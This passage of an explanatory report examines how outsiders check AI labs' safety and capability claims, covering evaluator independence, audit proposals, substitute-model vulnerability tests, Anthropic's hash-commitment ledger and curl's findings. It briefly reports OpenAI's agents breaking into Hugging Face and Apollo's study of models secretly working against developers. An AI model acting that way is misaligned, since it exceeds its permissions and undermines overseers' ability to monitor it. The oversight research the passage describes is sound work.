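METR had criticised Anthropic before for relying on such impressions. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February report on the risks of automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. The report's argument relied partly on a staff survey, and METR thought the sample, wording and framing were too poor for the results to provide much evidence about the risk. Anthropic nevertheless gave METR far more access later in the year.

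### Who pays, who chooses and who publishes

An evaluator that takes no money from a lab can still depend on it for data. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's offices. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that they had planned to spend two days there but needed six, over three visits, and that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

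The investigators changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and said that OpenAI's redactions had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they also said that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. Any evaluator who hopes to return has the same worry, and most readers would never learn how it had affected a report.

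Payment adds a more obvious conflict of interest. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator (one that works inside the lab) and will pay it directly. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already had a joint business group, under a partnership announced in December 2025. Accenture could therefore lose more than its evaluation fee if it offended Anthropic. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the lab they assess.

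Nonprofits can avoid the fee, but they still need money to pay their staff. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the evaluators needed "a viable business model" (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). Donations pay for METR's work, and Anthropic has discussed trials with other nonprofits, which would use their own money. Such funding makes evaluators less dependent on the labs but limits how many models they can examine.

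The labs also choose their evaluators. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm or support safety claims and to foster trust. These aims are reasonable, but a lab that wants trust has little reason to pick an evaluator who is likely to undermine it. Rumman Chowdhury told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

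A lab and its evaluators can disagree in good faith about publication, because a detail about how the lab trains a model may be both a trade secret and the best evidence that the model is risky. One contract that Reuters saw could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the lab's consent. Two of Reuters' sources said Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, though one of the sources said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions and that evaluators it already knew controlled their own conclusions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve the full text.

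In September, more than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter that set out minimum conditions for evaluators. These included control over their findings, broad access to the labs and protection from retaliation.

If a lab redacts a report, the evaluator can at least tell readers what kind of evidence is missing. In its November study of Anthropic, METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers knew the hidden evidence was not conclusive, although they couldn't check METR's judgement.

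### Proposals for regular audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing these private bargains with a profession similar to financial auditing. Auditors would have secure access to a company's confidential information, check its claims about safety and security, and publish conclusions that outsiders could rely on. They would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally.

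Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of confidence that an audit can provide. At the lowest, AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues describe this as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a minimum for advanced AI. They want the leading labs to reach AAL-2 soon, which would require auditors to see more confidential information and rely less on the company's statements.

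Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, AAL-4, and Brundage and colleagues say that neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet. An audit at AAL-1 could catch careless exaggeration, but a lab determined to mislead its auditors might succeed.

Audit results would also expire, because a change to a model or to the software around it can make a conclusion misleading within days or weeks. Each conclusion would come with its stated assumptions and lapse when they no longer held. For example, AISI's figure for Mythos Preview rose from 3 completed attempts out of 10 to 6 out of 10 by May.

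To keep auditors independent, the proposal would make them disclose their financial ties to labs. Standard contracts would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and people moving between a lab and its auditor would face a waiting period. A separate body would audit the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. In theory, a certifier paid by sellers can profit while revealing almost nothing, so this supervision matters as much as access does. Brundage and colleagues also want governments to require audits when they buy AI systems, which would give labs a commercial reason to accept audits before any law required them.

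Several of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain work and influence from such a system. Finding enough qualified auditors is a more practical difficulty, and the paper lists it among the most urgent challenges.

### The embedded evaluators promised in September

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily promised some of this access. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators and said they should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and give evaluators "employee level" access. Later that month, six companies agreed in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. The one-page accord did not say how the reviews should work.

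Anthropic's arrangement with METR came closest to the September promises. CNA reported that METR's team can publish without approval, subject to redactions, and has roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment staff.

OpenAI then made agreements with four organisations on 16 November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR would assess how well OpenAI monitors its models and look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. Transluce would look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, would help monitor training and find faults.

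Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. OpenAI agreed to let the group publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought OpenAI had retreated from Altman's pledge. He noted that the company linked the agreements to the White House accord and didn't mention the pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the programme much more restrictive than "employee level" access. OpenAI gives each evaluator access to what it considers necessary for a particular assignment, whereas an employee can often follow an unexpected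 lead.

Apollo's terms show how this could affect a report. OpenAI can redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but cannot remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. If an employee tells Apollo about a problem, Apollo cannot publish it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits Apollo's conclusions. This is better than silence, though readers would not learn what the employee had said.

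Employees may also be reluctant to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reported that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak, which OpenAI disputed. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but evaluators will learn less from interviews if staff believe his account.

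Goodfire's assignment resembles ordinary contract work more than an independent review. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of them. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but its owners also know what a good relationship with OpenAI might one day be worth.

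OpenAI's initial assessments cover how models behave during training and internal use, and whether its safeguards and tests work. None is designed to check whether a restricted model is as powerful as OpenAI claims, or whether a competitor already sells something as good. Faculty's work for Anthropic will include model evaluations, which could cover these questions, but Anthropic has given its newer evaluators more limited rights to publish. An embedded evaluator could examine records that AISI never saw and still not answer the sceptics in a dispute like the one over Mythos Preview, unless the lab also agreed to a comparison with its rivals' models.

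## Tests by outsiders who used other models

People without access to a restricted model can still test other models in its place. If a freely available model can do what the restricted one is praised for, the restriction protects the public less, and the lab has a weaker claim to have built something unique. But if cheap models could find serious flaws in operating systems, the public would have more to worry about.

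A substitute also has to match the ability that caused the alarm. Anthropic said that Mythos Preview could both find flaws and write exploits, the programs that take advantage of them. Outsiders have mostly tested whether other models can find the flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, concluded that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in writing exploits (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). It described the size of the advance in finding flaws as uncertain, because Anthropic's partners had also begun spending much more on the search. Even if another model found flaws equally well, part of Anthropic's safety rationale would therefore remain.

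### Small models and isolated code

AISLE, which sells a system for finding and repairing software flaws, published its test within two days of Anthropic's April announcement. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by AISLE's founder, Stanislav Fort, used two of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. One was a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system, that let it copy data from the network into a fixed space without checking that the data would fit. The other was the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, which is much subtler and depends on how the system compares very large numbers.

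Fort cut out the function that contained the flaw (a function is a block of code that does one job), explained some of the context, and asked each model to assess the function in a single request. He did not ask the models to search either system. All eight models spotted the FreeBSD flaw. The smallest used 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

The OpenBSD results were mixed, even though the request included a hint about where to look. GPT-OSS-120b, an open model from OpenAI, explained the whole flaw, and Fort gave it an A+. Kimi K2 got an A- for a partial explanation, and the other six models' grades ranged from B+ to F. Qwen3 32B, which had analysed the FreeBSD flaw correctly, called the OpenBSD code "robust". Fort describes this unevenness as a "jagged frontier", meaning that success at one security task does not reliably predict success at another.

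The models in the test had received the right function and some hints, so he called their results an upper bound on what they would achieve in a fully autonomous search. He accepted that Mythos Preview was almost certainly very capable and disputed only how exclusive its abilities were.

### False alarms on repaired code

A model that called every function flawed would also have scored eight out of eight on FreeBSD. After Fort published his results, a reader named Chase Brower gave one of the models the repaired version of the function, and it still reported a flaw. Fort then tested six models on both versions, three times each. They found the flaw in all 18 runs on the original code but also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time, and three models were wrong about the repaired code in every run.

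In this test, half of the code was flawed, and 18 of the models' 30 reports (60%) were correct. In real software, a much larger share of the code is sound. Suppose one function in 1,000 is flawed, and a model recognises every flaw but raises a false alarm on two in three sound functions. For every 1,000 functions, it will report the one real bug and about 666 false ones. Only one in 667 of its reports will be correct, even though the model is no worse than it was in the test. If a reviewer needs half an hour to check each report, finding the bug will take up to 333 hours, which is more than eight working weeks.

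Recognising a bug in isolated code differs from finding one in a large codebase, because whoever isolates the code has already removed nearly all the places where the model could raise a false alarm.

The false-alarm rate of two in three comes from a single function, and a repaired function looks much like the flawed original, so models may do better on ordinary code. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, the reviewer would face about 20 false reports for each real bug, which a security team could manage.

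Larger models have trouble with repaired code too. In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) tested 68 models on pairs of functions, one flawed and one repaired. Claude Opus 4.8 judged both correctly in only 18% of 1,000 pairs and called both flawed in 53%. GPT-5.2 judged both correctly in 11% and called both flawed in 82%. For 37 of the 68 models, there was no clear sign that the model could tell the two versions apart. The test is harsh, since some functions are dangerous only because of how other code uses them, and the models did not see that code. The test did not include Mythos Preview.

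### From one function to a whole file

Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, gave models more code to search. For *Needles and haystacks* (2026), it asked five models to find the vulnerability in the whole file containing the FreeBSD or OpenBSD flaw, and ran each model eight times per file. In those 80 runs, a model named the right function as its main finding only three times. In 18 other runs, the model mentioned the right function but put a different bug first. No model fully explained either flaw.

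Semgrep then gave the models just the function. The three leading commercial models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) now identified the FreeBSD flaw in all 24 of their runs. The OpenBSD flaw remained difficult, and Gemini missed it every time.

Semgrep (2026) disclosed interests of its own: several labs give it early access to their models, and OpenAI had just awarded it a grant for cybersecurity work.

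Mythos Preview had even less guidance than Semgrep's models, but far more resources. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic gave the model a whole project and let it run the software to check its suspicions. The model first ranked the files by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs. Many copies then worked through the files in that order, and a final copy checked each report. Anthropic ran this process a thousand times on OpenBSD for less than $20,000.

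Eight runs per file are too few to match that. A model that finds a flaw in one run out of ten has a 43% chance of missing it in all eight. Semgrep's results therefore show that the available models did not easily find these flaws from a simple request, but the same models might find them with Anthropic's tools and budget.

Two other tests fall between these extremes. For *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (David and Gervais, 2026), researchers at University College London gave three models the right file for each of six flaws linked to Mythos, along with tools for searching the code. The models found the intended flaw in 6 of 54 attempts, and four of those six were on FreeBSD. GPT-5.5 did best, with 5 of 18. The paper reports 1 of 18 for Claude Opus 4.7, but the model identifier it lists belongs to the much older Opus 4, so that result is probably weak evidence about Anthropic's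 newer models.

The security company Vidoc got better results than Semgrep by splitting the file into pieces. In Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, a model planned the split, and separate copies of it then examined one piece each. Claude Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three of these runs, after missing it in all eight of Semgrep's runs on the whole file.

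| Test | What the models received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort (AISLE) | One function, with hints | Found by 8 of 8 models | Fully explained by 1 of 8 models |
| Semgrep | One function | Found in all 24 runs of the three commercial models | Fully explained in 4 of 40 runs, one of which still called the code safe |
| Vidoc Security | One file, which the model split into pieces | Found in 6 of 6 runs | Found in 3 of 6 runs |
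| David and Gervais | One file, with search tools | Found in 4 of 9 attempts | Found in 0 of 9 attempts |
| Semgrep | One file | Right function as main finding in 2 of 40 runs | Right function as main finding in 1 of 40 runs |

The models and scoring rules differ between rows, so the table is only a rough comparison. Still, the same flaw could look easy or nearly impossible to find depending on how the testers presented the code. Vidoc's model split the FreeBSD file into 42 pieces, but the company didn't report how many false alarms came from the 41 pieces without the known flaw. In *Mythos* (2026), Semgrep's founder argued that finding a known flaw means little without such a count. He also thought that existing models could not easily replicate Mythos Preview.

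### A system that does the searching

Fort replied that the software around a model can do the searching. In *System Over Model*, he introduced a free tool called nano-analyzer, which sends every file in a project to a cheap model instead of choosing where to look. The model summarises each file, looks for flaws in it, and then reviews its findings several times to remove mistakes.

Fort ran the tool on about 35,000 files from FreeBSD's kernel, the core of the operating system, using GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's cheapest model at the time. Hundreds of findings passed the review. He examined the 30 to 40 that the tool ranked highest, using coding assistants to help. Several were real, unfixed bugs, and a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed at least one. The computing for this scan and his other experiments that weekend cost less than $100, not counting the time people spent checking.

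This answers Semgrep better than the original study did, because nobody told the tool which files contained bugs. The extra review also seems to reduce false alarms. When Fort ran six models through the tool on the file with the known FreeBSD flaw, the models found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and wrongly reported it in the repaired file in only one of 18. But he counted only reports of that flaw, so a run could pass even if it raised false alarms about other code in the file.

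An independent trial suggests that such false alarms are common. In *System Over Model, Tested*, the blogger clearbluejar ran Fort's tool with an open model on about 50 FreeBSD files. Thirty findings passed the tool's review, but only one was a real defect, and it was not the known flaw. Missing the known flaw was bad luck, because the model found it in all 17 repeat scans of the right file. The false alarms were a more lasting problem. The blogger, who sells a course on building such tools, added a step to check whether an attacker could reach the suspect code, which cut the 30 findings to five.

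As Fort says, a better system can make a weak model much more useful, but finding more flaws this way often requires more checking. *Antaeus* (2026) compared ways of using the same Claude and GPT models. A structured search of the whole codebase found many more flaws than letting the models choose where to look, but it also raised more false alarms.

AISLE profits if customers believe that the system matters more than the model, and Anthropic profits if they believe the reverse. The Next Web reports that AISLE advertises a false-positive rate below 5% and about ten times the cost efficiency of Mythos. In June, Fort claimed in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that the company matched Mythos at finding flaws, though not at exploiting them. He noted that public records credited AISLE and Anthropic with three FreeBSD flaws each. Other people had confirmed those flaws, so they are better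 evidence than a company's own test. But the count also depends on how long each company searched and how many of its findings are still secret. It also reflects the skill of AISLE's staff, which an attacker does not get by downloading the same models.

### What a fair comparison would hold constant

Semgrep later tested Mythos itself, through Anthropic's product Claude Security. The test used 144 real examples of one type of flaw, which lets a user open records that belong to someone else. According to Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* (2026), Mythos found 20 of them. GLM 5.2, a model with public weights, found about 23, and Claude Opus 5 found about 55. About four in five of Mythos's reports were correct, roughly the same share as for GLM 5.2.

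This is weaker evidence against a special ability than it looks, because the conditions were unequal. Claude Security was looking for many kinds of flaw at once, and Semgrep used a different method to match Mythos's reports to the known flaws than it used for the other models. The harness also had a large effect. GPT-5.6 Sol found 6.5 times as many flaws in its best harness as in its worst, a bigger gap than Semgrep found between any two models. The flaws in the test were also a different kind from those Anthropic had showcased in April.

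A fair comparison would give each model the same complete projects, with no hint about where the flaws are, and the same tools, budget and hours of expert help. The flaws should be new, so that no model could have learned about them in training. Reviewers who didn't know which model had written a report would count false alarms as well as real finds. AISI compared Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 on the same task with the same computing limit, but it tested attacks on a simulated network, not the search for unknown flaws.

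The right harness depends on the purpose of the test. Testing every model with the same harness shows how much the model itself contributes. A test of whether a restriction still protects anyone should pair each model with the harness that suits it best, as a determined attacker would.

Such a test should also vary the skill of the people using the models. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit by morning. If similar engineers got nothing usable from a cheap model and a free tool, the restriction would still hinder unskilled attackers, even if expert teams didn't need Mythos.

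## Bug reports, fixes and proofs that outsiders can check

People who cannot use a restricted model can still check some of what it produces. If a model reports a flaw in a program whose code is public, anyone with the skill can read the code and follow the reported steps to see whether the program fails. After programmers fix the flaw, the same steps should make the old version fail but not the new one. This check works whether the lab published the report for safety or for marketing.

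A lab cannot safely publish a serious flaw before someone repairs it. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, over 99% of the flaws it had found were still unrepaired, according to Carlini and colleagues. The public therefore had to wait a long time to see most of the evidence for Anthropic's claim.

### How a hash commitment works

Anthropic tried to bridge this gap by publishing hash commitments for some of the flaws. A hash function is a public formula that turns a file of any length into a short code. Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a web browser and wants to be able to prove it later:

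1. The researcher writes a report on the flaw and saves it as a file.
2. The researcher runs the file through the hash function and publishes the resulting code. In Anthropic's April announcement, each code had 56 characters.
3. The researcher sends the report privately to the browser's makers, who repair the flaw.
4. The researcher publishes the report.
5. Anyone can now run the published file through the same function. If the result matches the code from step 2, the file has not changed.

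Changing a single comma in the report would produce a completely different code. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the code to the report, so attackers learn nothing from the code as long as the report is hard to guess. If the report contained only the name of one of the browser's 50,000 files, an attacker could run every name through the function and see which one matched. Nobody knows how to write two reports with the same code either, so the researcher can't swap in a better report later.

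In May Anthropic began publishing a ledger of such codes, which had 7,349 entries by 2 November. Each code covers a file that records the project, the location of the flaw, a description, steps for reproducing it and the severity ratings known at the time. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) specifies the file's exact layout, including the lack of spaces between elements, because a stray space would prevent a match.

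A match shows that the text is unchanged, but not that it is true. Carlini and colleagues pointed out in a footnote that the files behind their codes "could be empty". A lab could also commit to 1,000 guesses and later publish only the 50 that were right. Outsiders can detect this by counting the codes the lab never opens, and Anthropic makes that possible by promising not to remove any code from the ledger.

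Anthropic can still mark a finding as withdrawn. If it does so before revealing the finding, outsiders see only the code and a date. Anthropic may have withdrawn the finding because it was wrong, because it duplicated a known flaw, or because someone edited the report, which changed its code. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, examined the ledger after its late-summer update and counted 245 withdrawn findings and 202 fixed ones. Some of the withdrawn findings were probably false alarms, but nobody outside Anthropic could tell how many.

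A hash commitment doesn't prove its own date. The "date committed" in the ledger comes from Anthropic's records and can be earlier than the day the company calculated the code. Garrity (2026) wrote in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice, in bulk, so its dates for revealing findings were misleading. To establish a date, outsiders need a copy of the code that someone other than Anthropic saved at the time. The codes in the April announcement are easier to date because anyone who archived that page has such a copy.

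Anthropic promised to open the April commitments no later than 135 days after it reported each flaw. Its general policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026), is looser. Anthropic aims to share details after 90 days or once a fix is out, whichever comes first, but it usually withholds full technical details for 45 days after a fix and allows extensions. Garrity (2026) reports in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that by June, ten findings had passed the 90-day mark and Anthropic had not disclosed them. Because the policy allows these exceptions, outsiders could not easily tell whether Anthropic had broken it.

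### From 198 reviews to 37,966 candidates

In April Anthropic said it had found thousands of flaws of high or critical severity, the top two of four levels. Its contractors had reviewed 198 reports by then. They gave the same severity rating as Claude in 89% of them, and came within one level in 98%. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected that Anthropic had extrapolated from these 198 reviews to "thousands".

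The main weakness was how Anthropic selected the 198 reports, rather than how few there were. It sent the most severe findings to reviewers first, so the 89% might not hold for the others. Had it picked the reports at random, the figure would have been accurate to within about four percentage points. The 89% also measured agreement about severity, so it did not provide the error rates that Heidy Khlaaf had asked for.

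Anthropic gave a fuller answer on 22 May, when it launched a public dashboard. The later figures in this table come from the dashboard's 2 November version (Anthropic, 2026).

| Stage | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates (every crash or suspected flaw that Claude reported) | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
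| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Repaired | 97 | 629 |

Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went out without an outside check, partly because some maintainers (the people who look after open-source projects, often as volunteers) asked Anthropic for unreviewed findings. Anthropic warns on its dashboard that these 3,225 reports may contain false alarms.

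The 629 repairs are the most convincing of these figures, because a maintainer who changes the code has usually accepted that something was wrong with it. Anthropic also calls repairs a more reliable measure than the firms' verdicts, though a slower one. Repairs amount to only 12% of the reports, but the other 88% were not necessarily mistaken. In May, Anthropic said some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design repairs.

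Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the data-transfer program curl, reported in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) that his project was receiving more than one security report a day from all sources, four to five times the 2024 rate. He spent almost all his working days on them. A maintainer with that workload may leave a real but minor flaw unfixed for months.

The dashboard counts 3,635 of the 5,087 reports as "acknowledged", which means only that the maintainer replied, perhaps to disagree. It also lists 733 security advisories, but this is not the number of flaws, because one flaw can have both a CVE (a public identifier for a known vulnerability) and a separate notice on GitHub, which hosts many projects' code. One FreeBSD flaw on the list has two CVEs.

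Anthropic's totals combine the findings of Mythos Preview with those of other Claude models. They are good evidence that Anthropic's models find many real flaws, but it is hard to tell from them what the restricted model could do that the others couldn't.

### Records that did not match

Outsiders can also compare Anthropic's records with one another. In June Garrity found only 27 repaired flaws in the ledger, although Anthropic had claimed 88 published advisories. The ledger also lacked CVE-2026-4747, the FreeBSD flaw Anthropic had showcased in April. After the next update, Anthropic claimed 421 repairs on its dashboard, but the ledger showed 202. One list contained 70 CVEs and another 82.

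The 45-day wait after a repair may explain part of the difference, because a flaw can be repaired before Anthropic reveals it. The wait doesn't explain why two lists of published CVEs didn't match. Garrity suspected that AI had helped compile the ledger and that people had not reviewed it enough.

Anthropic has since corrected some of this. The FreeBSD flaw now appears on its public list, and in November the company explained that three of its totals had fallen since October because many reported findings turned out to be duplicates of its own earlier ones. A company that wanted only the largest numbers would not have removed the duplicates. But anyone who quoted the October totals overstated how many separate flaws Anthropic had reported.

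Garrity also found that maintainers had fixed 18 of the disclosed flaws before Anthropic reported them. In one case, AISLE had found a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and supplied the fix well before Anthropic's report. Because two parties found the same flaw independently, the case supports the accuracy of the findings, but it also weakens the claim that only a restricted model could have found the flaw. Some of the tests with substitute models had already cast doubt on that claim.

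### The candidates nobody outside has reviewed

The true-positive rate of 94.2% applies only to the 17% of candidates that outside firms have reviewed. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reported a warning about the May figures. Echo, a software supply chain company, thought the reviewed findings were probably not a random sample, so their high accuracy might reflect the quality of the best candidates.

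Anthropic's own numbers support Echo. By May, Claude had rated 6,202 of the 23,019 candidates (27%) as high or critical severity, but about nine in ten of the findings reviewers had examined came from that group. Prioritizing the most serious flaws was a sensible way to protect the public, but it makes the accuracy of the remaining candidates hard to estimate.

How easily a bug report can be confirmed also depends on the type of flaw. Most of the CVEs on Anthropic's list concern memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory it is supposed to use. Software tools can detect these errors automatically when they occur. Carlini and colleagues reported that an earlier Claude model found 112 such bugs in Firefox and that all of them were real. A flaw in a program's logic, such as a login check that runs in the wrong order, is harder to confirm because someone has to decide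 what the program was meant to do.

On 2 November, 31,590 candidates had no outside review. The overall accuracy depends heavily on how many of them are real:

| Share of unreviewed candidates that are real | Real findings in total | Overall true-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 94.2%, as among those reviewed | About 35,800 | 94% |
| 50% | About 21,800 | 57% |
| 10% | About 9,200 | 24% |

Anthropic could narrow this range with little extra work by sending the firms a random sample of 400 unreviewed candidates, one-sixteenth of the number they have already reviewed. The result would be accurate to within about five percentage points.

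Even if every unreviewed candidate were false, the firms would still have confirmed about 6,000 findings, some of them duplicates. The selection problem therefore only slightly weakens the claim that Claude finds many real flaws. It matters more for judging how useful the model would be to an attacker who has no such reviewers.

### Severity ratings that did not hold

A model can find a real flaw and still overstate its severity. Echo examined 27 of the flaws that had received CVEs by May. Claude had rated eight of them Critical, 15 High and four Medium. Independent scorers and the affected maintainers rated one Critical, 16 High, eight Medium and two Low, agreeing with only one of Claude's eight Critical ratings.

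Claude rated a flaw in Temporal, a system for running long computing tasks, as Critical and described how an attacker could use it to take control of other users' tasks. The maintainers rated it Low, at 2.3 out of 10, because the attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. A model given only the code may lack information about how hard such a credential is to get.

Garrity found a similar gap among the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer rated. Claude put 91.5% of them in the top two levels, compared with 51.3% for maintainers. He did not say how many flaws this covered. He also complained that Anthropic left out the individual judgements behind each rating, such as whether an attacker needs an account, so outsiders couldn't see which ones Claude and the maintainers disagreed on.

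On Anthropic's dashboard, outside firms gave the same severity rating as Claude to 88.0% of 1,868 findings. But both rated most of those findings High, which raises the average. Of the 302 findings that Claude rated Critical, the firms agreed on 170, or 56%, and that figure is a better guide to whether a Critical rating is reliable.

The dashboard's sample may also leave out many of the findings whose severity Claude most overestimated. In May, 1,587 of the findings that Claude had rated High or Critical proved real, and reviewers kept 1,094 of them (69%) at those levels. The equivalent share in November's comparison was 96%. Claude's ratings may have improved, but the November sample includes only findings on the ledger. Anthropic prioritizes reporting the most severe findings, so those that the firms downgraded may never have reached the ledger.

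Maintainers have some reason to rate a flaw lower, because a high rating embarrasses their project and may force an urgent release. But they know how people use the software, and Anthropic's policy is generally to accept their rating. Ratings of single flaws can also understate what a model can do with them, because an attacker can combine several lesser flaws. Mythos Preview chained four to break out of a web browser's protections.

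### Two rounds at curl

curl is a good place to compare the lab's count with a maintainer's, because Stenberg publishes the verdicts of his security team. The program and its library transfer data over the internet and run in more than 20 billion installations, including phones, cars and games consoles.

Stenberg was offered access to Mythos Preview through the Linux Foundation and accepted, but never received it. Someone else ran the scan and sent him the report on 6 May. He writes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that the model examined 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities.

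After several hours of work, Stenberg's team confirmed one of the five reported vulnerabilities and rated it Low. Of the other four, three were false positives that described behaviour the project had already documented, and one was an ordinary bug. The report also listed bugs that it did not call vulnerabilities, which brought the total to about twenty, with few false alarms.

Stenberg concluded that the hype around the model was "primarily marketing". He saw no sign that it found flaws much better than the AI tools his project, curl, had already used, which had led to between 200 and 300 fixes in the previous eight to ten months. He acknowledged that the earlier tools had easier bugs left to find and that curl is only one project. His evidence also concerns finding flaws, whereas much of Anthropic's alarm was about the model's ability to write attacks.

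Later events count against the possibility that the list was short because curl had hardly any flaws left. According to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*, a subsequent release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, four Medium and 14 Low, which people had found in a community effort after the Mythos scan. One had been in the code for 25 years, so it was there when Mythos scanned it. A single scan may not have been enough, given that Anthropic ran its process a thousand times on OpenBSD.

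The second round was much larger. At the end of October curl joined OSS Scanner, a service in which Anthropic scans important open-source projects. On 5 November the project received an automated email announcing 45 vulnerabilities, one rated Medium and 44 Low. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's first verdicts:

| Verdict by curl's maintainers | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
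| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

In the last case, following the report's advice would have created the vulnerability it described. The finding that Anthropic had rated Medium was downgraded to Low. Stenberg thought the reports were high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities", and said the project might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed so trivial.

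Stenberg does not think Anthropic discloses which model runs the scans, so this result is not evidence against Mythos Preview in particular. curl had also recently raised its standard for a Low-severity vulnerability, so some of the 36 ordinary bugs might have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier.

### Why reviewers and maintainers count differently

The maintainers judged five of the 45 findings to be vulnerabilities, but 41 pointed to a real problem in the code. Accuracy is therefore 11% or 91%, depending on which findings count as correct. The 91% figure is close to the true-positive rates on Anthropic's dashboard, which may be because of how true positives are defined.

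The security firms count a finding as a true positive if they judge that the flaw is real, even if someone has already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it, for instance because no attacker could normally reach the affected code. A maintainer instead asks whether the flaw breaks a promise the project makes to its users. If curl's documentation tells programmers not to pass a certain kind of input to a function, a crash on that input may be a real flaw but not a vulnerability in curl.

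Anthropic is open about these definitions, but many readers will take "94.2% true positives" to mean that 94 in 100 findings would let someone break in. Anthropic also has a practical reason to rely on the firms, since it learns a maintainer's view only after sending a report. But the firms, unlike most maintainers, work for Anthropic.

A programmer who wants cleaner code can use all 41 findings, but someone judging whether a model is too dangerous to release should care more about the five, and would also want to know whether any of them led to a working attack. Since 26 October, according to Stenberg, curl has asked people to submit Low and Medium severity reports publicly, so outsiders can read each of these reports and dispute the verdict.

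### Cryptographic attacks that harm nobody

A lab can avoid much of the secrecy around software flaws by choosing targets whose flaws are safe to publish. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that the company's researchers had used Mythos Preview to develop new attacks on a proposed standard for signing messages and on weakened versions of existing ciphers. None of the attacks affects any system in use, so Anthropic could publish the details immediately.

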